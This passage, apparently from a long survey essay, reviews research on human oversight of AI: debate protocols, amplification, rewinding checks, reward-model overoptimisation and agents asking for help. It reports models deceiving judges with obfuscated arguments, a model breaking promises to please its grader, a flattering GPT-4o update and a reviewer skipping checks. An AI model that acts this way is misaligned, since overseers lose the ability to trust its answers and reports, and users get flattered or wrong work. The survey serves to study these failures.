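A company can't safely stop checking until it knows that the error rate is below the threshold. If the true rate were 0.85%, the chance of finding no defects in n drafts would be (1 − 0.0085)^n. This falls below 5% at about 352 drafts, so the company needs that many clean audits in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. At 20 minutes each, the audits would take about 117 hours. The results would apply only to the same kind of task, and a new model would need its own evidence. The calculation also assumes that an audit never misses a defect, but in Lijo's model every check of limited length sometimes misses one.

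### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures each. Some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time, and its instructions stated that each lookup takes 3 minutes and each missed error wastes ten hours. Under those assumptions, checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

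The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it that errors were more common, but it didn't increase its effort gradually, as it would have if it had followed the formula. In 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or above it always checked everything.

Lijo then gave the reviewer model drafts of which 30% were wrong. When the model knew this, no errors escaped. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Based on the time values in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

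The test supports the prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse, but only for one AI model that had been given the costs. People seldom know what an escaped error will cost and may not do the arithmetic. The test also contradicts the assumption in Lijo's formula that a search is never quite complete, since nine lookups covered everything in these briefs and caught every planted error. A full check of a short list of facts like this can bring the escape rate to zero.

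The results also depend on other assumptions. If a worker stops as soon as she finds a defect, a better AI model lets slightly more defects through. If the chance of finding a defect follows a different curve, the logarithmic formula fails, but too much trust still never leads to more checking or fewer escapes. The method of checking may also be unable to find some defects. For example, someone who reruns the same tests for an hour won't find a bug that the tests don't cover. Finally, the mathematical model keeps κ constant, even though people search less well when defects are rare.

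### The slow step limits the gain

No matter how quickly AI writes a draft, someone has to describe the task, wait for the result and check it. Suppose a task takes H minutes without AI, and describing, waiting and checking take P, L and V minutes. Then AI can't make the task more than H/(P + L + V) times faster, even if every draft is perfect. This is a version of Amdahl's law from computing, which says that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

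Lijo applied it to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an answer. GPT-5 produced an answer in about 4.5 minutes, so GPT-5 with expert review could be at most 3.6 times as fast as an expert working alone. An instant answer would raise this limit only to 3.7. OpenAI counted only the model's time when it announced that AI could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster".

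The 109 minutes came from people grading answers for the test. An ordinary user might need less time, which would raise the limit. The actual gain can be smaller than the limit, and AI can even slow people down, as METR found in its trial with experienced developers.

### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap, human ability to check it will become the scarce input that limits growth. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would hold back the rest. By Amdahl's law, if that 1% took as long as before, the work as a whole could get at most 100 times faster.

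In their model, tasks run from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. Automating a task costs i/K, where K measures the available computing power and knowledge. A company automates the task if this is less than w, the wage of a person. Checking the result costs

wt/S,

where t is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer finds out almost immediately whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience helps because an expert can often spot a problem before the outcome reveals it. The company can afford to check only if the cost is below its budget, B.

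As K grows, the cost of automation falls towards zero for every task. K doesn't appear in the cost of checking, so more and more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company may still use AI for this work, because it gets the profit while other people bear part of the harm.

Automation could also make checking more expensive. People gain experience by doing routine work and lose it without practice, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators. If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody gets extra training, experience in the model eventually falls by half and every check costs twice as much. Experts may speed up this loss, because their corrections become training data that help AI do more of the work. Catalini and colleagues propose realistic practice for junior staff, tools that reveal errors sooner, and laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause.

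The paper's conclusion relies heavily on assuming that computing power makes work cheaper without making checking cheaper. This isn't always true. A computer can quickly check a formal proof that took enormous effort to find, so t can be tiny for some very hard problems. The paper warns that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check, and it adds a large penalty for this to the model but doesn't estimate its size from data. If AI can help people check reliably, checking may not become as scarce as it does in the model.

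### When an agent should ask

If human attention is scarce, an agent shouldn't ask for approval of everything. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models how an agent might decide when to ask. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the person chooses at the same time whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can replace an action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. If the agent acts alone, the action goes ahead whatever the person chose. The researchers chose this rule to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily, so the model offers no protection against an agent that doesn't want to ask.

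Their main theorem is that if the agent does at least as well at some step by acting alone as by asking, the person does no worse when it acts alone. This holds under two assumptions. The first is that the situation is a potential game, meaning that there is a single quantity, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever either player alone changes their behaviour. The second is that the part of the person's payoff that the potential doesn't cover does not fall when the agent stops asking.

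If the agent does at least as well by acting alone, the potential can't fall. The person's payoff changes by the same amount as the potential, plus a part that the second assumption keeps from falling. So the person can't be worse off.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same payoffs, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever is good for the agent is good for the person by definition. The hard part is building an agent whose goals match the person's. Small differences can add up over time. If the agent values each step at 99% of the one before, the person could lose up to 400 times the largest single-step difference between either player's payoff and the shared one.

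When the agent and its overseer share payoffs, the agent should ask if the expected harm from not asking exceeds the combined penalty for asking and overseeing. In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always makes a step safe, then asking is worthwhile, considering that step alone, when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. As with Lijo's threshold, the worse the possible damage, the smaller the risk that justifies a check.

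The researchers also prove that if the agent and the person have any safe way of working together, one such way uses the least oversight, and neither can do better by departing from it while staying safe. To use this result, a designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation, which may be harder than deciding when to ask. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by the same researchers, instead describes a method that aims to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target by raising an agent's caution after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a harmless one.

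The Oversight Game was tested on 144 simulated tasks in which an agent used tools such as email and payment services. In one task, a user asked the agent to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model played the human and oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps. The simulation guaranteed a safe outcome whenever the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw. Real people may be less attentive and may approve a bad trade even when the agent asks.

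## Theory of how a weak checker could supervise a stronger system

Scalable oversight relies on work often being easier to check than to produce. Suppose a courier wants a round trip that visits each of 200 towns exactly once, and only some pairs of towns have a road between them. Finding such a trip can take impractically long, but checking one takes minutes, because the courier only has to confirm that every road exists and that no town is missing or repeated. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses this puzzle to illustrate the difference between P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most researchers believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it.

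Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it. If an AI system says that no such trip exists, the courier has nothing to inspect and may have to repeat the whole search. The same is true of a claim that a program has no security holes. Leike and colleagues accept that yes-or-no questions are an exception, but argue that people can ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write. Asking helps only if there is an explanation people can follow.

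### Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model. To compare two transit system designs, she might ask the copies to estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks, and then combine their answers. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, and she uses copies of the improved model in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, who proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), assume that a person with several copies does at least slightly better than one copy alone. They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to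 split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, so the test doesn't show whether people can split real problems.

Recursive reward modelling keeps the reward model of RLHF but gives the human rater AI assistants. Leike and colleagues imagine training a system to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the rater too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Developers train these assistants in the same way, on narrower tasks that people can judge more easily. If no assistant covers some aspect of the novel, the writing system may do anything with that aspect. An assistant's mistakes may also cause larger mistakes in the system it helps to train, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow or shrink from one level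 to the next.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. The first system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the second, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind.

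The judge sees only one line of argument, not a full comparison of the world's holiday destinations, and the two systems that chose it each had a reason to find the other's weakest point. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to give true answers, and after training it can answer the question without a debate.

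### A million steps in twenty rounds

Suppose Alice and Bob add up a ledger of 1,048,576 payments into and out of a company's account, which started empty. Alice says the final balance is £5,210,000 and Bob says it is £5,180,000. The judge has no time to add up a million entries, so she asks both for the balance after entry 524,288, the halfway point. If their figures differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and if they match, it began in the second. Either way, she now has half as many entries to search, and she asks for the balance in the middle of those.

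After 10 rounds, 1,024 entries remain, and after 20 rounds only one does. Alice and Bob agree on the balance before entry 612,204 and disagree on the balance after it. The entry is a refund of £15,000, which Alice added and Bob subtracted. The judge reads it, sees that the company received the money, and declares Alice the winner.

An honest debater that can add up the ledger always wins this game. All its balances are correct, so the last balance both debaters agree on must be correct, and the liar's mistake is in the next step. A ledger of a billion entries would take 30 rounds.

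Alternatively, Alice could write out every step at once and Bob could point to the one he thinks is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that if a circuit of s simple logic gates can do the computation, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For about a million gates, that is 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the gate Bob is pointing to, and the other three are the values Alice gave for its output and two inputs, out of the million or so values she has to write down.

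### The PSPACE theorem and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. A polynomial-time judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows within the same kind of limit, however long it takes. The computer can reuse its memory, so it may run for an exponential number of steps. For example, PSPACE includes working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly.

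The proof treats a debate as a game. Let q be the question and H the judge's procedure for accepting or rejecting an argument. With only one system offering a solution x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" These are the problems in NP. If a second system can reply with an objection y, she can settle whether there is an x that H accepts whatever y is, or in symbols

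∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". Mathematicians already knew that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a statement with a polynomial number of these alternating phrases.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good argument, and that the judge follows her procedure without error. In practice, people tend to accept weak arguments for conclusions they already believe. The debaters must also be opponents, because two systems that cooperate could agree on a lie. The halving method also requires a computation with no randomness. If each step involves chance, a liar can pick outcomes that look plausible individually but are extremely unlikely in combination.

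The theorem assumes that the debaters already play well and does not cover how to train them. Irving and colleagues worry that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both systems might learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to expose. Lying would then start to win again.

They also ran a small test in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. Both programs could consult the judge freely while planning their moves, which debaters can't do with a human judge.

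### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the ledger example, the honest debater could work out every balance. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when the honest debater can't do this. In debates between people about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was.

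Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors, which nobody has published. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides her claim into two parts: the number has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. Bob knows that one part is false but has to guess which. Alice then divides the part he picked in the same way. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance that Bob's first 20 guesses are all right is about one in a million. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

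The judge can't simply reject long arguments of this kind, because an honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. A dishonest opponent can then reply that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, nearly every step the judge looks at is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring trick would work, because Bob could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But they found no similar rebuttal in the physics debates, and as far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. To build one, a debater keeps adding plausible claims, each with about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, until some are false and nobody can tell which.

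Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Under this restriction, debate covers roughly the problems whose solutions someone could write out in full and check quickly, which is probably a much smaller class than PSPACE.

### Two ways round the problem

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose a debate in which one debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. They prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. For example, an AI might draft a long contract in which a misplaced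 comma could cost millions, and a rater would have to read only a fixed number of sentences.

Doubly-efficient debate also handles steps that involve chance. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of their sum determines the outcome of the step. If one debater chooses its number at random, the other can't influence the result. The main drawback is that someone must be able to write out the full reasoning in steps that a careful person could check. For a large pull request, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of code works.

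In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change what Bob has to do instead of writing everything out. In the factoring example, he gives each part of Alice's claim a probability of being true, perhaps 50%, rather than having to say which part is false. Alice must then pick one part and say whether his figure is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she has no good part to pick, and Bob wins. The researchers prove that Bob can, on average, find probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

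This makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose she has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance and treats them as independent, he gives the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right, and she will struggle to show that 99% is too low. The theorem therefore requires her to have at least one *stable* way of dividing up her claim, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't much affect the probability of the whole. For a pull request, she might supply many overlapping tests, none of which is decisive. If no stable division exists, she loses even though she is right. A false claim should lose on average whether or not the argument is stable, so the restriction makes the method less useful but not less safe.

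An early version of this theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected the definition.

### Arguments that depend on every detail

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, describes a simpler method in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a statistical assumption, and puts the number at 66. If most papers don't support it, the true number is at most 49, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of exposing her. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new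 rules let him win by pointing out that her conclusion depends on so small a margin.

The chances multiply when claims rest on further claims. With five levels and a one in four chance at each, Bob catches a lie in about one run in 1,024, so he needs about 3,000 runs to be 95% sure of catching it. Following every branch instead would mean examining about 9.5 billion claims.

In prover–estimator debate, Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's, and the guarantee holds on average across questions. Sensitive debate makes honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and its guarantee holds for each question. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To do better, researchers would have to know something about how people's judgements relate to one another.

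### When neither system is truthful

These guarantees against false answers all require one honest debater. If both debaters are copies of a deceptive model, neither may object to a false answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore studies methods for questioning a single system without trusting it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the resources needed for checking.

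Whoever controls the computer running an AI model can make the model forget each question before asking the next, which a detective can't do with a suspect. They save the model's state, ask a question and then restore the saved state. The model's answers therefore can't depend on one another, so it has no advantage over a model that had to decide all its answers in advance.

The method works for long computations that rely on many human judgements, provided that changing a small share of those judgements would not change the result. If that share is 5%, a model that reports a false result must have misreported more than 5% of the judgements, so 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported judgement. In Guan and colleagues' test, an image classifier stood in for the human. The checker consulted it about 76 times, while doing the whole computation directly would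 have required up to 67 million consultations.

Rewinding fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset, so it would be hard to use on an agent with access to the internet. The contract with the misplaced comma doesn't meet the robustness condition, because a single wrong judgement could change the outcome.

### True evidence, chosen to mislead

A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate and still come away with a distorted view of other matters. Suppose two systems debate whether a medicine lowers blood pressure, and it does. The honest side could win by citing ten sound trials that were all run by the same company, which could also raise the judge's opinion of that company's other products.

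*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses doubly-efficient debate in which some steps involve chance. The debater reports a probability for each step, and an opponent who disputes one wins only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. Even in the easiest case, where the margin is 1/600, the formula requires the judge to draw more than 19 million samples to settle one dispute. So even when the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the task, it can still be too many for people to make. The constants were probably chosen to simplify the proof, and a practical version might need far fewer samples.

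A debater can shift every estimate by slightly less than the margin and still win. Each shift can carry a little information about something else, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest also checking for estimates that lean in the same direction over many rounds. This allows less bias but takes more work, and it addresses only the kind of bias they studied. Their results come from a mathematical model, so they don't show that trained systems behave this way.

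### Facts the judge hasn't learned

If an AI system's main advantage is having learned facts that people haven't, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues, there may be no chain of small steps to show the judge. For example, a model trained on a million scans might recognise a tumour from a pattern that no doctor has noticed. The model could point to earlier patients with the same pattern, but the judge would then need trustworthy records of what happened to them. Barnes and Christiano had a similar concern, because debate checks step-by-step reasoning but a model also learns things by generalising from data.

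*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* also points out that there may be a winning strategy that the debaters cannot learn. They do not know at first how the judge decides and have to infer it from her verdicts. In some of the paper's constructed problems, opposing debaters never learn to give the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn after a limited number of mistakes. This is a difficulty for debate, which relies on opposition to keep the debaters honest.

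Errors by the judge can do more damage in debate than in ordinary training. A system trained on example answers can usually reduce its error rate to about the rate of mistakes in those answers. In debate, each wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers on some problems, so even a judge who rarely makes mistakes may train a system that often gives wrong answers.

### From ideal players to trained models and people

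A theorem about ideal players shows that a method can work and what assumptions would have to hold for it to work in practice. If a real debate following the same rules ends with the wrong answer, at least one assumption must have failed. Perhaps the honest side missed the flaw, the judge misread the last step, or the question couldn't be divided up in the required way. Researchers can test for each of these failures.

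The theorem doesn't show how often trained models will tell the truth, because they won't play perfectly. A model that wins 90% of its debates may be honest most of the time, or it may be good at a particular kind of deception. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal play would also be nearly honest, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

Most debate theorems define human judgements as correct, so they can't show whether people are good enough judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who can make mistakes while checking a single model's claim. More checks give better protection against a false claim, but also make it more likely that a true one is rejected. If someone carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the claim after any failure, a true claim has only a 67% chance of passing 20 checks. The accuracy of real judges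 has to be measured in experiments.

Limits proved for ideal players apply more directly to real ones. If perfect debaters need thousands of attempts to find a hidden lie, trained models following the same rules won't reliably find it in ten, unless they can use some feature of human judgement that the theorem leaves out.

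## Experiments on more and less human feedback

Researchers can measure what human feedback contributes by changing how much of it an AI system gets, or when, while keeping everything else the same. In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), AI systems learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots without seeing the score. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and the systems trained against a reward model built from those choices. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

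The researchers normally collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward model kept learning from the system's latest behaviour. In one test they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead, and the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so early clips probably show a lot about losing points and very little about winning them.

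Both versions learned from about the same number of comparisons, so the difference came from the timing. In this test, a program made the comparisons by looking up the real score, so even feedback without mistakes can be of little use if it comes too early.

### Pushing too hard against a fixed reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model keeps training against a fixed reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against one of these, then scored the results with the gold model. The small model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell.

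The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Both curves depend on d, the distance between the optimised model's behaviour and the original's. (Formally, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) For best-of-n, the gain in true quality is

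R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With best-of-n, the gain follows a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it falls to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

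Two kinds of error produce this shape. Any reward model's scores contain some noise, so the top-scoring answer gets part of its score from luck. This makes the real gain smaller than the scores suggest, but ordinary noise can't make quality fall. Quality probably falls because the language model starts writing answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and the reward model scores them wrongly. This could explain the drift towards longer answers, if longer answers tended to be better within the range of lengths in the original comparisons but not far beyond it.

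Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The common precaution of penalising the language model for moving away from the original had the same effect as stopping training early. Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too.

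### Fresh ratings and more ratings

If developers divide training into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh ratings in each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with small language models and another AI stand-in for people. With a single round, true quality collapsed once the model had moved far enough from the original. After four rounds, quality held up much better at the same distance, even when the reward model learned only from the newest ratings and so had no more data than in the first round. Keeping all the old ratings as well worked best.

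Even with fresh ratings, improvement slowed after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. The researchers got the best results by starting each round from the original language model. When they continued from a model that had already learned to exploit the reward model, later feedback often failed to correct the problem.

Collecting more ratings in advance has steeply diminishing returns, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

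√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. This fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, very closely. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. It also makes little sense to let K grow much beyond log M, because the extra optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

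The proof assumes that whoever chose the answers to compare didn't know which were likely to be good. Developers who keep collecting comparisons on the model's improved answers violate that assumption, and may learn more from each comparison.

### Plenty of feedback, wrong lesson

The gold models in these experiments were right by definition, but human raters can prefer an answer that is bad for them, and training on their ratings can make wrong answers more convincing.

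In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

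OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading an answer, and a person who is told that their business plan is brilliant may click it well before the plan fails. OpenAI had a very large number of these clicks, but in this case the opinions of a few testers gave better warning of the problem.

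A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A model that aims to please its grader is hard to tell from one that aims to do what its developers want, because a good grader rewards the same behaviour. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

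The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In 14 other tests, mostly of coding style, the models also tended to side more with the grader as training went on. Their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less.

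This was one training run, the trend varied between tests, and the public version of o3 had further training. The result still limits what we can expect extra feedback to do. If a model has learned to please whoever grades it, a grader who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether that behaviour would continue without grading.

### Agents that can ask for help

Other experiments vary whether a person can step in while an agent works, without changing the agent's training. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o in 150 sessions, split equally between three tasks. The person and the agent could message each other and edit the same document at any time. People preferred the joint result to one from an agent given only the initial request in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for summaries of related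 research. They may have favored work they had helped to produce.

The researchers also ran the tasks with an AI model playing the user and a limit of 30 steps. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 99% of travel plans alone but only 68% with the simulated user. The plans it finished with the simulated user were better, scoring 0.65 out of 1 instead of 0.58, but if unfinished plans count as zero, collaboration lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.44. Another version of the agent, which decided before each step whether to act, send a message or wait, finished 94% of the plans and averaged 0.64 with unfinished plans counted as zero. Real users always got a finished result because they kept pushing for one.

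In a further test, 20 professionals compared two ways of working with the same agent, one in which they could step in at any time and one in which they had to take turns with it. They preferred the first in 70% of comparisons.

Coding tasks give a more objective measure of success, because researchers can run tests on the result. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 500 real reports of software problems after an AI model had removed most of the detail. The agents worked either alone or with a simulated user who had the full report. Asking the user questions raised the success rate by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while the older Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

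In that comparison, the instructions required the agents to ask. When asking was optional, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of cases with missing details. Qwen 3 Coder, another strong coding model, never asked, even when told that asking was critical to success.

Newer models still often failed to notice missing information and ask for it in 2026. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, each with three to five essential pieces of information removed or muddled. With all the information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39% and 9%. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve by guessing, so the drop should be smaller in ordinary work.

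Many gaps in a task become visible only once the work is under way, so an agent that asks all its questions before it starts can miss them. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" looks clear until the agent finds that nothing in the racing data defines "quick". On the database problems, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

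Developers also seem able to teach models to ask good questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking about missing information and avoiding needless questions. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds it hadn't trained on.

### The same answer, sooner or later

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, come closest to measuring the effect of feedback distance itself. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. The agent couldn't ask for it, so only the timing varied. They ran more than 6,000 trials, including some with complete instructions and some in which the information never arrived.

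Timing mattered most when the agent didn't know what it was supposed to produce. These results are for one set of short tasks, each needing about 6 to 20 actions. The percentages are the chance of at least one success in three attempts.

| When the missing information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
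| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Correcting the goal early helped almost as much as giving perfect instructions, but correcting it late didn't help. Timing mattered less for information about a missing data source, because agents could partly make up for the gap by exploring. A very late answer may have done harm, perhaps because the agent disrupted nearly finished work. Each type of information had only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

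Late feedback sometimes helped. On a set of coding tasks, telling the agent about a missing rule after 90% of the work was done raised success from 56% to 68%. A rule such as "don't change this file" may affect only part of the work, while the wrong goal can spoil all of it.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None of the three asked early enough to correct a misunderstood goal.

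One simple rule is for an agent to ask a human for help only when it is stuck. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tried this in the building game Minecraft, where an agent may wander about looking for stone because it doesn't know to dig. Their agent asked a human expert after repeatedly failing at the same step. They report that success rates rose by 32% on normal tasks and by nearly 70% on hard ones. The rule works well in a game where failure is obvious, but it wouldn't help an agent that is confidently building the wrong thing.

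*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes another approach, a browser agent that predicts when the user would want to step in and asks only then. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version that asked for confirmation throughout. The study was preliminary, and people had used the earlier version first. It measured their opinions of the agent, not how many errors they caught.

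### When involving a person gives worse results

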